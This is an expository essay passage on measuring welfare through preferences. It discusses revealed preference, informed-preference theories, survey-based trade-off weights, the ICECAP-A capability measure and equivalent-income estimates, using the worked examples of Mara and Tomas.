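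The same reasoning applies to shopping, where anything a person can afford counts as available. Suppose Mara spends $10 a month on tea and coffee. In May a tea costs $1 and a coffee $2, and she buys two teas and four coffees. In June the prices swap, and she buys four teas and two coffees. Each month's basket would have cost only $8 in the other month, so both times she could have afforded the other basket but passed it over. Either her tastes changed between May and June or her purchases don't come from a consistent ranking.

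Much of the appeal of reading preferences from choices was that economists no longer seemed to need access to anyone's mind. Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that did without utility as a psychological quantity. In his approach, utility is just a set of numbers that ranks options in the order people choose them. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* sets out the argument that people choose what they prefer and are better off when they get it, so their choices measure their welfare. He suspects that the ease of measuring choices may be the only reason to accept this.

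Some economists treat "welfare" as a technical name for a person's preference ranking, as Fumagalli (2025) notes in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. This definition is safe, but a rise in "welfare" then no longer implies that anyone's life has got better.

### What Tomas thought he was refusing

Tomas chose between the two jobs as he understood them. Suppose he thought the easier job meant filling in forms all day, when it actually meant designing footbridges. His refusal then shows that he prefers his present work to filling in forms, but not whether he prefers it to designing footbridges.

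Tomas may also have refused because he wants an easy life but suspects the new employer of lying about the hours. An economist who knew either what he wanted or what he believed could work out the other, but the refusal alone isn't enough to work out either. Observing more refusals may not help, because he may distrust every employer.

Other evidence can partly fill the gap. Researchers can ask Tomas what hours the letter promised and compare his answer with the letter. Fumagalli mentions such factual questions, as well as eye-tracking data that show whether people looked at all their options. Other people can check both kinds of evidence. But researchers were meant to learn preferences from choices without needing evidence about what Tomas believed and noticed.

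Economists also need to know how people see their options before they can tell whether their choices are consistent. In an example of Amartya Sen's, a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken one if there had been two. She obviously isn't confused, but she breaks the weak axiom because she chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and reverses that choice in the second. Economists can restore consistency by treating "the last apple" and "one of two apples" as different options, but only if they know about her manners. And if they can redescribe options however they like, they can make any behaviour look consistent, so the axiom no longer rules anything out.

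### What nobody gets to choose

Economists can use house prices to infer how much people value clean air, as they did for the ranking of American states, but only if air quality differs between places where people can afford to live. If the air is dirty everywhere Mara could live, nothing she buys will show how much she wants clean air, because nobody can sell it to her. She can vote for a party that promises clean air, but her vote won't show how much she values it, because she is also voting for the party's tax policy.

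Preferences about other people's loyalty are harder to read from choices. Tomas can choose to spend his evenings with his friends, but he can't choose whether they defend him when he isn't there. He can't buy their loyalty either, since he wants friends who are loyal without being paid. On preference theory, their loyalty may matter a great deal to how well his life goes, but a measure that uses only his choices will leave it out.

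To include such things, researchers have to ask people, for example, how satisfied they are or how they would trade one good for another. Economists have therefore used satisfaction surveys to study, for example, how much people mind their neighbours earning more and how much inflation they would accept in return for lower unemployment (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012, *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*).

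### Choosing what is worse for oneself

Choices don't always show what is better for the chooser. Fanciullo points out that people sometimes knowingly sacrifice their own welfare, as when someone takes on a harm in another person's place. Such a person may be perfectly informed and rational, but needn't be better off for getting what they chose.

Fanciullo traces the trouble to an ambiguity in "prefer", which he illustrates with an example from Daniel Hausman. Jill has promised her husband to stay sober, so she drinks water with dinner. We can say either that she preferred the wine but kept her promise, or that, given the promise, she preferred the water. Fanciullo borrows Heathwood's terms for the two senses. A *genuine* preference reflects only what attracts or repels her. A *behavioural* preference reflects everything that moves her to act, so she can prefer going to the dentist in this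 sense without any enthusiasm for it. He argues that choice is closely connected with behavioural preferences, and welfare with genuine ones. If he is right, an economist who watches Jill pour the water has observed the wrong kind of preference for judging her welfare.

The distinction works best for reluctant sacrifices. But a father may give up his career wholeheartedly to look after a sick child. His preference is then genuine in Fanciullo's sense, though he may still be worse off.

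People also act on desires about things remote from their own lives, such as the wish that a stranger be spared migraines. These choices cause a similar problem even when they involve no sacrifice. If Tomas signs a petition to protect a species of deep-sea fish, his choice reveals a preference that may have no bearing on his own welfare.

### Counting only informed preferences

The usual fix is to count only informed preferences about the person's own life. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, discusses Richard Arneson's version, in which a person's welfare depends on the preferences she would have on her own behalf after ideally long deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without reasoning errors. Arneson calls the good on this view "an empty basket" that each person fills according to her own considered evaluations. If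 that is right, the evaluator doesn't have to decide what is worth wanting.

Like Heathwood, the economists Ben McQuillin and Robert Sugden doubt this. They say that ideas such as "complete information" are "inescapably normative". Suppose Mara resolves every January to save $200 a month, but spends it every month. She knows her income and habits perfectly well both when she plans and when she spends. An evaluator who calls the plan her real preference and the spending a lapse relies on a view about the value of prudence. Someone who admired spontaneity could equally dismiss the plan as a product of anxiety.

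Deciding which preferences concern a person's own life takes judgement too. Tomas wants his friends to do well, partly for their sake and partly because their lives affect his. Some theorists also exclude preferences on openly moral grounds. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to exclude those that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice, though such preferences may well be informed, consistent and concerned with the person's own life.

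People's preferences also change, which would be a difficulty even with perfect information. Voorhoeve imagines Paul, who has an artist's preferences. If he goes to art school, he will keep them and become a struggling artist, but if he goes to business school, he will become a successful banker and come to care about banking instead.

Voorhoeve puts numbers on Paul's preferences by scoring the life Paul now considers the best he could have as 1 and the one he considers the worst as 0. If Paul is indifferent between life as a struggling artist and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst, the artist's life scores 0.8. The banker's life scores 0.3 by his present preferences, but he would score it as 1 once he had a banker's preferences.

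An evaluator who scores each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it will favour business school, by 1 to 0.8, but one who uses his present preferences will favour art school, by 0.8 to 0.3. The first approach disregards Paul's present interest in what he comes to care about, while the second disregards how he would see his own life for decades afterwards. Paul already has all the relevant information, so giving him more won't resolve the conflict. Voorhoeve concludes that it may be better to measure welfare by a list of goods that people with many different ideas of welfare can recognise as valuable.

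### Fumagalli's defence

Fumagalli thinks preference theory can survive these objections if it doesn't require too much of people. He defends counting the preferences people can form from accurate information and careful judgement, even if they don't know everything and aren't entirely consistent. He rejects counting whatever people happen to prefer, and also counting what they would prefer with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. How much people need to know can depend on the choice, and presumably they need to know more to choose an operation than to choose a meal.

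Sugden and others object that economists who look for such preferences are imagining a perfectly rational agent inside each person. Fumagalli answers with a rule from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that doesn't require one. Under this rule, option A is better for someone than option B if she never chooses B when A is available. If her choice between them changes with something irrelevant, such as which comes first on a form, the economist leaves the comparison unsettled. The economist may set a choice aside if it was a demonstrable mistake, meaning that she misunderstood an option in a way that conflicts with the information she had, and would otherwise have chosen differently. An example would be if Tomas refused the offer because he misread the 35-hour week in the letter as 60 hours.

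The rule often gives a range instead of a single answer. Suppose Mara would pay up to $8 for a concert ticket after reading one description of it and up to $12 after reading another, equally accurate one. Under the rule, she is better off buying the ticket at $5 but not at $20, and whether she is better off buying it at $10 is left open. This is a strength, because the economist doesn't have to claim to know which description brings out what she really wants. But Bernheim concedes that the rule may settle little where people's choices are inconsistent throughout.

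Fumagalli also argues that people tend to do better when they satisfy informed and consistent preferences. The benefit of consistency is fairly easy to show. If Tomas's preferences ran in the circle described earlier, he might pay $1 to swap teaching for the desk job, another to swap the desk job for bridges, and a third to swap bridges for teaching. He would be back at teaching with $3 less, which is a loss by his own standards.

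The argument about information depends more on a theory of welfare. Anyone who claims that informed people end up with more of what matters to welfare needs some idea of what matters. Fumagalli accepts that economists rely on value judgements when they reconstruct preferences, but attributes this to the concept of welfare, which is partly evaluative, rather than to a defect in preference theory. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers a different theory, since every theory has the same problem. But Fumagalli thereby concedes the critics' point that reconstructing preferences still depends on the evaluator's values.

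Self-sacrifice also remains a problem. If a mother knowingly gives her son the larger portion every time, Bernheim and Rangel's rule implies that the smaller portion is better for her. To avoid this, the economist has to find out whose good she had in mind, and her choices alone won't show that. Fumagalli's general reply to disputed cases is that many other cases are undisputed, and that rival theories have disputed cases of their own. He is right about both, but self-sacrifice is not rare, which makes his reply less reassuring.

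Sugden draws a more radical conclusion from people's inconsistency. He thinks economists should stop trying to satisfy preferences and instead widen the range of things people can choose, whatever they turn out to want. Fumagalli (2022), in *Preferences versus opportunities*, objects that this allows very few comparisons. If one town has every kind of job that another has and more, it offers more opportunity. But if one has a shipyard and the other a university, Sugden's test can't rank them. Counting the kinds of job won't help until someone decides which differences between jobs are important, which is hard without asking what people prefer.

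### Preferences as evidence

Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argue that if people are trying to benefit themselves, and are good judges of what will benefit them, their preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them. But Hausman and McPherson deny that satisfying a preference is what makes someone better off. Similarly, if a skilled mechanic buys one used car instead of another for herself, other buyers have reason to think it is the better car, though her choice didn't make it better.

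This handles the difficult cases well. The mother's choice of the smaller portion is poor evidence of what is good for her, because she wasn't trying to benefit herself. Tomas's refusal is poor evidence if he misread the letter. It also seems that the economist need not choose a theory of welfare, since a hedonist and an objective list theorist can both learn from someone who judges well.

Sarch argues that this does not yet solve the problem for welfare economics. Someone still has to show that people's self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least that they are the best evidence available. We can judge a mechanic by whether the cars she repairs break down. To judge whether Tomas is a good judge of his own welfare, we would need another way to tell how well his life is going, and the theories differ on what to look for.

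Hausman replies that we know enough without a complete theory, because health, happiness and enjoyment generally contribute to welfare. That lets us conclude that people are poor judges of loans whose terms they can't follow, but it doesn't help with Tomas, who gave up some enjoyment for harder work. A hedonist will take his refusal as a sign of poor judgment, while someone who values achievement will take it as a sign of good judgment. Fumagalli makes a similar objection and notes that Hausman himself admits the conditions for treating preferences as evidence are often not met.

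### Do people choose what they expect to make them happier?

If welfare were happiness, researchers could at least start to test how well choices indicate welfare. They would need to know how often people choose what they expect to make them happier, and how accurate those expectations are. To study the first question, Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 American adults by telephone and 633 students at Cornell University.

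The researchers described imaginary choices between two options. One choice was between a job that pays $80,000 and leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep a night and a job that pays $140,000 but leaves time for only six. Most participants said both which option they would choose and which would give them a happier life. Some versions asked instead about satisfaction with life, or about how happy participants would feel in a typical week. On average, the two answers matched 83% of the time.

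Among students who answered both questions, the match depended heavily on the choice. The percentages leave out those who expected no difference in happiness.

| Choice | Would choose the option they expected to make them happier | Would choose the other option |
|---|---|---|
| A free apple or a free orange | 95% | 5% |
| A family gathering or saving the $500 air fare | 83% | 17% |
| More sleep or more income | 75% | 24% |
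| A painter's fame after death or a higher income now | 75% | 25% |
| An interesting internship or a boring one that helps a career | 62% | 38% |

The mismatches mostly ran in one direction. In the choice between internships, 35% of the students would take the boring one although they expected the interesting one to make them happier, and only 3% would do the reverse. If the mismatches were just careless answers, they would be split more evenly.

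The 83% figure depends on the options the researchers offered, so it isn't a general measure of how far people pursue happiness. Some of the Denver patients chose between fame and income several times, with a different income each time. On average, 12% gave mismatched answers at any one income. Among those who responded to higher incomes in the expected way, 22% gave mismatched answers at one or more incomes. Asking the same person both questions may also have affected the answers. When the researchers put the two questions to different people, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.8 when the same people answered both.

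The students also compared the options on eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness was easily the best single predictor, accounting for 38% of the variation in how strongly students favoured one option over the other. The eleven other aspects together accounted for 21%, and adding them to happiness raised the total only to 41%. With everything else held constant, a one-point difference in expected happiness went with a 0.46-point difference in the strength of the choice. The next largest figures were 0.12 for a sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and the family's happiness, and 0.06 for social status. The other aspects mattered more for the internships, where they raised the share of variation accounted for from 24% to 37%.

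Money also weighed more in people's choices than in their predictions of happiness, in all seven scenarios that offered more of it. Benjamin and colleagues warn that when economists use satisfaction surveys to put a price on things like clean air, the price may therefore be higher than what people would really pay. Suppose cleaner air raises satisfaction by 0.2 points and an extra $1,000 a year raises it by 0.1. The air then seems to be worth $2,000 a year. If money counts for twice as much when people choose, the figure that matches their choices is only $1,000.

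The choices were imaginary and the happiness was only what people expected, so the study can't show how often real choices make people happier, which also depends on how well they predict their own feelings. It also can't show whether the students who picked the boring internship were wrong to do so. A hedonist can say that they put too little weight on how they would feel, as some psychologists have said of similar results, while a preference theorist can say that they wanted a career more than they wanted to be happy. The students mostly agreed with the preference theorist. When the researchers asked whether any such mismatches in their answers were mistakes, only 7% said yes, although 23% thought they might regret them.

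Even if the mismatches weren't mistakes, they don't all show that something besides happiness is good for the chooser. Some students said they were weighing their own happiness against that of family and friends, which may be a reason to give up some of their own welfare rather than a further part of it. In a small additional test, the researchers asked students to choose between a world with the political and economic freedoms that American women have gained and one without them. Of the students who didn't choose the world they expected to be happier in, more chose the world with the freedoms. These students may have thought that freedom makes a life better even when it doesn't make it happier, or only that a world without those freedoms was unjust.

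## Weighting many goods by the trade-offs people say they would make

Loyal friends aren't for sale, so researchers can learn little from people's actual choices about how much they value loyalty. But researchers can describe two imaginary futures, one with more dependable friends and one with better health, and ask people which they prefer. From enough answers, they can estimate how much weight people give to each good. The evaluator then doesn't have to decide for herself whether friendship counts for more than pleasure.

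In *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2012, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and two other economists listed more than a hundred aspects of life and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between bundles of them. They wanted to use these choices to build an index of each person's welfare that governments could track alongside national income.

### Weights in place of prices

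Economists already combine different things into one number when they calculate a country's real consumption. They multiply the quantity of each good by its price in some base year and add up the results. Prices can serve as weights because they reflect the trade-offs people make when they shop. If a coffee costs twice as much as a tea and Mara regularly buys both, one more coffee must be worth about twice as much to her as one more tea. Otherwise she would be better off buying more of one and less of the other.

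Health and friendship have no prices, so Benjamin and colleagues put estimated weights in their place:

*change in welfare* ≈ the sum, over all aspects, of *weight* × *change in level*

In symbols, Δ*u* ≈ Σ (∂*u*/∂*x*ⱼ) Δ*x*ⱼ, where *u* is welfare and *x*ⱼ is the level of aspect *j*, such as health. The weight ∂*u*/∂*x*ⱼ is the aspect's *marginal utility*, which is how much welfare rises per unit for a small increase in that aspect, with everything else unchanged.

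Researchers need different data for the two parts of each term. They measure changes in level by asking people how much of each aspect they have now and asking again later, as life satisfaction surveys do for a single aspect. For some parts of health, they could use a physical test instead. They find the weights through a separate survey about trade-offs, which they have to repeat from time to time because the weights people give each aspect may change as their lives do.

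Suppose Mara gives up some pleasant evenings to help a friend through a divorce. Her pleasure falls by 2 points, her friendship rises by 2 and her achievement stays the same. Suppose a survey of many people gives weights of 0.40 for a point of pleasure, 0.35 for friendship and 0.25 for achievement. Her welfare then changes by 0.40 × (−2) + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = −0.1, so on these weights she is slightly worse off.

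### What Americans said they would choose

Benjamin and colleagues took most of their 136 aspects from philosophers, psychologists and economists, and added some of their own. For example, they broke religion into 15 aspects that non-religious people may value too, such as having people around who share one's beliefs. Of the 136 aspects, 113 concern the respondent's own life and 23 society as a whole.

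Each respondent saw 30 pairs of imaginary options online. In the pairs about personal decisions, the options differed in two, three, four or six aspects over the next four years. One option might offer somewhat better health and the other much more pleasure. Respondents said which option they preferred, and whether slightly, somewhat or much. A computer picked the aspects and ratings at random, so the researchers could separate the influence of each aspect from that of the others.

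The table gives some of the weights for personal decisions. A weight of 0.46 means that switching which option has "much more" of an aspect shifts the average answer by 46% of the length of the answer scale.

| Aspect | Weight |
|---|---|
| Overall well-being of you and your family | 0.46 |
| Happiness of your family | 0.43 |
| Your health | 0.42 |
| Being a good, moral person and living by your values | 0.40 |
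| How satisfied you are with your life | 0.31 |
| Having people you can turn to in time of need | 0.28 |
| How happy you feel | 0.26 |
| Your sense of achievement and excellence | 0.21 |
| The amount of pleasure in your life | 0.20 |
| The happiness of your friends | 0.19 |
| Your material standard of living | 0.11 |
| Your social status | −0.06 |
| Your power over other people | −0.09 |

Family, health and morality ranked well above pleasure. Achievement and pleasure were too close to rank, because each estimate has a standard error of almost 0.02. Feeling happy stood out less here than in the survey about jobs and internships, perhaps because this list includes family, health and security as separate items, so "happy" covers less.

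The respondents decided for themselves what "much more" pleasure or health would be, so the weights are not amounts per point on a questionnaire. A researcher can't, for example, multiply 0.20 by a two-point fall in Mara's pleasure score. The sample was also more educated and more often white and married than the American population.

The results look fairly solid in other ways. When an option listed more aspects, each one had less influence, but their order stayed roughly the same. The weights from people who finished the survey in under eight minutes were much closer to zero, as one would expect from careless answers, and the main results exclude those people. Other researchers can put the same questions to new people. Benjamin and colleagues also promised to post their data and code, so that readers who dispute the list of aspects can re-estimate the weights with their own.

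But a public calculation can still rest on disputable choices, such as whether to accept the negative weights for status and power. Much other research suggests that people care a lot about how they rank against others, so respondents may have reported the preferences they would like to have instead of the ones they act on. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that these more reflective preferences may be a better guide to welfare. They may be right, but this is the same sort of judgement as deciding that Mara's savings plan is her real preference and her spending a lapse.

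As with actual choices, people may also prefer something that isn't better for themselves, such as being more moral at great personal sacrifice. The weight of 0.40 for morality is therefore good evidence of what these Americans say they care about, but weaker evidence of what makes their own lives go well. A researcher who equates welfare with life satisfaction could use the same method but ask which option would leave people more satisfied, so that the weights reflect expected satisfaction rather than preference.

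The weights also change with the kind of decision. In some of the pairs, respondents voted on policies that would affect everyone in the country. In these votes, freedom from corruption, injustice and abuse of power had the largest weight, 0.39. Among the aspects that appeared in both kinds of decision, freedom from pain rose from 49th place to 10th. A government would have to choose between the two sets of weights, or let citizens settle the weights in public debate.

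### Counting the same thing twice

With a long list, researchers are less likely to leave out something important but more likely to count something twice. If Tomas's sister recovers from depression, both "the happiness of your family" and "the overall well-being of you and your family" will rise, and the index will add both increases, weighted 0.43 and 0.46, although they are largely a single improvement.

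Benjamin and colleagues propose a test for such overlap but haven't yet carried it out. Suppose people would give up 3 units of health for more life satisfaction, and 3 units for a stronger feeling that what they do is worthwhile. If the two don't overlap, people should be willing to give up about 6 units for both together. If they would give up only 4, they presumably think the first improvement already includes part of the second.

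Van der Deijl doubts that this would solve the problem. Health and pleasure would probably fail the test, since feeling well is part of being healthy, yet dropping either from the list would leave out something people care about. He also points out that the test can't distinguish between one thing listed under two names and two things where one causes the other. Someone who wants education partly for the income it brings will value the two together at less than the sum of their separate values, although education and income are plainly different. The test can help researchers find overlaps, but they would still have to decide what to do about each one.

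### Mara's own weights

The weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 came from pooling many people's answers. Suppose Mara's own answers would have given 0.30 for pleasure, 0.50 for friendship and 0.20 for achievement. With her own weights, the months she spent helping her friend change her welfare by 0.30 × (−2) + 0.50 × 2 = +0.4. The same months count as a loss under the pooled weights. According to preference theory, her own weights are the right ones.

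Benjamin and colleagues agree that pooling people's answers is strictly justified only for people who would make the same trade-offs at their present levels, and that governments should not pool everyone as the study did. The study pooled everyone because each person answered only 11 questions about personal decisions, far too few to estimate 113 separate weights.

These weights pool all respondents. When groups were compared, their weights were highly correlated, from 0.86 between liberals and moderates to 0.91 between men and women. Some goods still ranked very differently. A sense of purpose came 9th among people who attended religious services at least monthly and 72nd among everyone else. Having many options in life came 5th among those over 45 and 35th among younger people.

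Similar group averages are also weak evidence that individuals are alike. If half of all men and half of all women cared intensely about friendship and the rest hardly cared, men and women would give it the same average weight, but that weight would be wrong for almost everyone.

Even Mara's own weights are accurate only for small changes from her present life. Losing one point of pleasure may lower her welfare by 0.30, and losing a second may lower it by 0.60, because she has less pleasure left. The first extra point of friendship may raise her welfare by 0.50 and the second by only 0.20. Her welfare would then change by −0.90 + 0.70 = −0.20, whereas fixed weights give +0.40.

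If her preferences have this shape, fixed weights always make a large change look better than it is. A fall in the index still means she is worse off, but a rise may not mean she is better off. Researchers can sometimes find out whether she is by surveying her again after the change. If her old life scores lower than her new one under the new weights, her life has improved.

### Five capabilities instead of 136 aspects

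Health economists needed a questionnaire that patients could fill in within minutes. The ICECAP-A covers five *capabilities*, which are things a person is able to have or do. *Assessing the validity of the ICECAP-A capability measure for adults with depression* lists them as stability (feeling settled and secure), attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy (being independent), achievement, and enjoyment. The developers chose them after interviewing members of the public. Respondents pick one of four levels for each capability. Because the questions are about what people *can* have, someone who could easily see friends but prefers solitude may still choose the top level for attachment.

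The weights come from a survey of 413 randomly sampled people in the UK, reported in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument* (Flynn, Huynh and colleagues, 2013). In this *best–worst* task, people read a description of a life, with one level for each capability, and pick the best and the worst thing about it. Levels that people often pick as best get high values, and levels they often pick as worst get low ones. The researchers then set the scale so that having the lowest level of every capability scores 0 and having the highest level of every capability scores 1.

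Each level has its own value, so the steps between levels needn't be equal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rising from the second level of attachment to the third adds 0.08, while falling from the top level of enjoyment to the third takes away 0.02. If Mara's months with her friend changed her answers this way, her score would rise by 0.06. Anyone else whose answers changed the same way would get the same increase, even someone who finds other people's troubles exhausting and would much rather have kept the enjoyment.

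Flynn and colleagues found two groups of people in the UK with different preferences, but could say little about who belonged to which group. The weights have also been used outside the UK. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* reports scores for parents in China, calculated with the UK weights because no Chinese ones existed. The Chinese version of the questionnaire had also replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness", so the scores combine Chinese parents' answers about kindness with the value that British people placed on love and friendship.

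### Van der Deijl's four demands

Both measures involve compromises, and van der Deijl (2017), in *Can welfare be measured with a preference-satisfaction index?*, argues that any index of this kind must. Under preference theory, the index should be *individual*, using each person's own preferences, and *unrestricted*, counting whatever she cares about, even her football team. Policy-makers also need it to be *comparable* between people, so that they can tell who is worst off and whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. And it has to be *practicable*, which rules out questionnaires that people couldn't finish.

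| | Benjamin and colleagues' index | ICECAP-A |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted? | Nearly: 136 aspects | No: five capabilities |
| Individual? | No: pooled weights | No: pooled weights |
| Comparable? | No | Yes: everyone is on the same scale from 0 to 1 |
| Practicable? | Demanding | Yes: five questions |

Van der Deijl argues that the demands conflict by counting combinations. To know someone's preferences completely, researchers would have to know how she ranks every possible combination of levels. Five aspects with four levels each can combine in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways, already too many for one person to compare. He counts 129 aspects in Benjamin and colleagues' list, which gives 4¹²⁹, or about 4.6 × 10⁷⁷ combinations, and the full list of 136 gives even more. Researchers could shorten the list, but then the index would no longer be unrestricted. They could also pool people's answers, but then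 it would no longer be individual.

Van der Deijl adds that this is only partly a criticism of the ICECAP-A. Its developers use people's preferences as a guide to what is valuable, but don't claim that welfare consists in satisfying them. Someone who thinks five capabilities matter for everyone has no reason to want an unrestricted list. The criticism applies fully only if one treats the questionnaire as a measure of preference satisfaction.

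### How far statistics can help

Researchers can value an enormous number of combinations without asking about each one, provided the value of improving one aspect doesn't depend on the levels of the others. For five capabilities with four levels each, they can then work out the value of all 1,024 combinations from 20 numbers, one for each level of each capability. Flynn and colleagues estimated these 20 numbers. Similarly, if 129 aspects each have a constant weight, 129 numbers are enough.

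A model that gives each aspect of well-being a separate value assumes that how people trade off two aspects doesn't depend on the others. Van der Deijl objects that when someone's health collapses, she may change her mind about how much achievement is worth compared with freedom from anxiety. Researchers could let every pair of aspects interact, which for 129 aspects would add 8,256 numbers, far fewer than 10⁷⁷. They could begin with the pairs most likely to matter. They could also test the assumption, for example by checking whether people in poor health give friendship a different weight.

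Statistical models can reduce the pooling too. The follow-up study, *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), collected over a million choices about 126 aspects from 3,358 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, or about 300 choices each. Another version of the paper reports over half a million choices from 896 people, or more than 550 each. The researchers replaced "slightly" and "much" with numbers and estimated weights per point on a scale from 0 to 100. They also asked people for their current levels, so this time the weights and the levels come from the same people and use the same units.

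In slides from 2024, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues describe a *hierarchical* model that lets individuals differ. Such a model estimates a person's weights partly from her own answers and partly from everyone else's, and her own count for more when they are more informative. In Mara's case, the pooled weights gave −0.1 and her own gave +0.4. If her own answers count for half, the result is +0.15, which has the right sign but is too small. If they count for a tenth, the result is −0.05, which has the wrong sign. The result is positive, meaning that she is better off, only if her own answers count for more than a fifth.

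So modelling helps most with people who answer many questions or resemble the average, and least with unusual people who answer only a few. Few people would answer 300 questions for a national survey, but a government could ask a smaller sample to do so and look for characteristics, such as age or religion, that predict people's weights. Mara would then get the weights of people like her, which would probably be closer to her own than the national average is.

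More data wouldn't make up for an aspect that the researchers never listed, or make the index comparable between people. Mara's choices show only the ratios between her weights. If we multiply all her weights by ten, she makes the same choices, but her gain becomes +4 instead of +0.4. The size of Tomas's weights is just as arbitrary, so nobody can tell from the two indices which of them has gained more. The ICECAP-A avoids this by setting everyone's worst state at 0 and best state at 1, but that is a decision about how to compare people, and their choices can't settle it. This part of van der Deijl's argument applies however many combinations there are, and better statistics wouldn't answer it.

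### Turning a whole life into an income

Some economists use trade-offs to express welfare in money. A person's *equivalent income* is the income at which she would be indifferent between her actual life and a life with that income and some fixed reference conditions, such as perfect health.

Suppose two people each earn $2,000 a month and have the same bad back. One would accept as little as $1,200 a month in exchange for perfect health, so her equivalent income is $1,200. The other hardly minds his back and would accept no less than $1,900, so his is $1,900. The measure ranks her as worse off because the bad back matters more to her. It uses individual preferences and still puts everyone on one scale.

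This method doesn't satisfy all of van der Deijl's demands at once. To keep the questions manageable, researchers include only a few aspects of life besides income. They also have to choose the reference conditions. With perfect health as the reference, people who mind their illnesses count as poor. If the reference were a bad back, these two people would have the same equivalent income, $2,000. Their preferences can't determine which reference is right.

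In *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, a University of Antwerp working paper, Burone and Decancq (2026) estimated equivalent incomes for 2,050 Dutch adults, based on income, health and social relations. Each person repeatedly chose between their present life and an imaginary one with less money but perfect health and perfect social relations, which were the reference conditions.

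The imaginary income started at half the person's own and then moved up or down depending on the answer. Suppose Mara earns $2,000 a month. She turns down the imaginary life at $1,000, so her equivalent income must be above that. She accepts it at $1,500, so her equivalent income must be below that. The next offer is $1,250, halfway between. Each answer halves the remaining range, so after ten answers a range of $2,000 shrinks to about $2. (The starting offer may influence people. Burone and Decancq acknowledge that it could bias the estimates towards half of a person's income.)

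### When people can't say which life is better

At $1,250, Mara may not know which life she would prefer. Most surveys would make her pick one. Burone and Decancq let people answer "I don't know" and stopped the questions when they did. They took this answer to mean that the person's preferences are *incomplete*, so that by her own standards neither life is better and the two aren't equally good. Mara's equivalent income is then the whole range from $1,000 to $1,500 rather than a single number.

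Of the Dutch respondents, 26% gave this answer, and 18% had done so by the fourth question. After up to ten questions, half of all respondents had a range of €2 or less, while a few had one wider than €2,300.

Burone and Decancq think "I don't know" answers mostly reflect a real difficulty in comparing lives, not carelessness. People took longer over a question when they answered "I don't know". Healthier people gave this answer less often, which makes sense if perfect health is easier to imagine for someone who nearly has it.

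This evidence counts against carelessness more than against confusion, because confused people also take longer, and people who found the questions unclear were more likely to answer "I don't know". The English translation of the question asks which situation the respondent would choose "without a doubt", so someone with a mild preference and a small doubt could reasonably answer "I don't know". The 26% figure may therefore overstate how many people have no preference at all.

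Whatever causes the ranges, a government that wants to help the worst-off has to decide how to use them. Suppose Mara's equivalent income has a range of $1,000 to $1,500, and Tomas's is exactly $1,200. Mara is worse off than Tomas if the government uses the bottom of her range, but better off if it uses the top.

Burone and Decancq show that a few conditions lead to a simple family of rules. Suppose that only the two ends of the range matter, that raising either end never lowers welfare, and that a person whose range is a single figure has a welfare equal to that figure. Suppose also that a higher top can make up for a lower bottom at a fixed rate. A person's welfare must then be

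(1 − α) × *bottom of the range* + α × *top of the range*

for some number α between 0 and 1. The fixed rate does most of the work in the proof. It lets us replace any range with a single figure that is just as good, and that figure is the weighted average. For Mara the result is $1,000 + α × $500, so she is worse off than Tomas if α is below 0.4 and better off if it is above. Burone and Decancq defend the fixed rate as the simplest assumption that makes the choice visible. Someone could reject it, but would still need some other rule for turning ranges into a complete ranking.

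Setting α at 0 sounds like the cautious option, because it never assumes that someone is doing better than she may be. In the Dutch data it had an odd effect. Of the tenth of respondents who came out worst off, 65% had answered "I don't know", and their average income was €1,606 a month, not far below the overall average of about €1,800. Many were in the bottom tenth mainly because their ranges were wide. With α at 1, only 20% of the worst-off had given that answer, and their average income was €1,075. Fewer than half of those in the bottom tenth under one rule were still there under the other. (The paper gives the figure as 42% in one place and 45% in another.)

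We can't conclude that the low-α rule is a mistake without knowing why these people couldn't choose. They were in worse health than the average respondent, and people who are seriously ill may find it hard to say what they would give up to recover. A rule that ignores this uncertainty could overlook someone who is doing very badly. Burone and Decancq say that no value of α is neutral, and their data could not provide one.

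The disagreement does not affect most comparisons. For about 88% of pairs of respondents, the same person ranks as better off at every value of α, as long as the same value is used for both. Burone and Decancq suggest that a government could concentrate on people who are among the worst-off at both extremes of α, and leave the other cases open. That would be a sensible way to decide whom to help first, but it doesn't settle whether to prioritize someone like Mara, whose position depends on α.

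Benjamin and colleagues gave their American respondents no "indifferent" option, to discourage laziness, so people who couldn't compare two options had to say that they preferred one at least slightly. If they picked at random, their answers pulled the estimated weights towards zero. A low weight in that survey may therefore mean that people cared little about an aspect of life, or that they cared about it but didn't know how to trade it against anything else.

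## Observing friendship and achievement, and agreeing in public on their worth

An index needs levels as well as weights. Tomas's 8 for friendship and Mara's 2 for achievement are invented, and a researcher would usually get real scores by asking them. But friendship and achievement, unlike pleasure, happen partly in public, so other people can check some of the answers.

### Who counts as a friend

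If Tomas says that Ben is his friend, we can check by asking Ben. Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues did this with 84 students on a management course in *Are You Your Friends' Friend?* (2016). Each student scored every other student from 0 ("I do not know this person") to 5 ("One of my best friends"), with 3 meaning "Friend", and predicted the score they would get back. When students scored someone as a friend, they expected the same in return 94% of the time, but only 53% of the friendships (413 of 775) were mutual. In five other surveys, the mutual share ranged from 34% to 53%.

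These figures probably overstate how often people are wrong about who their friends are. The researchers seem to have counted pairs of people, not individual claims of friendship, because each mutual friendship contains two returned claims, so the number of returned claims would be even, and 413 is odd. If so, the 413 mutual pairs contain 826 claims and the other 362 pairs contain one each, which means the other person returned about 70% of the claims.

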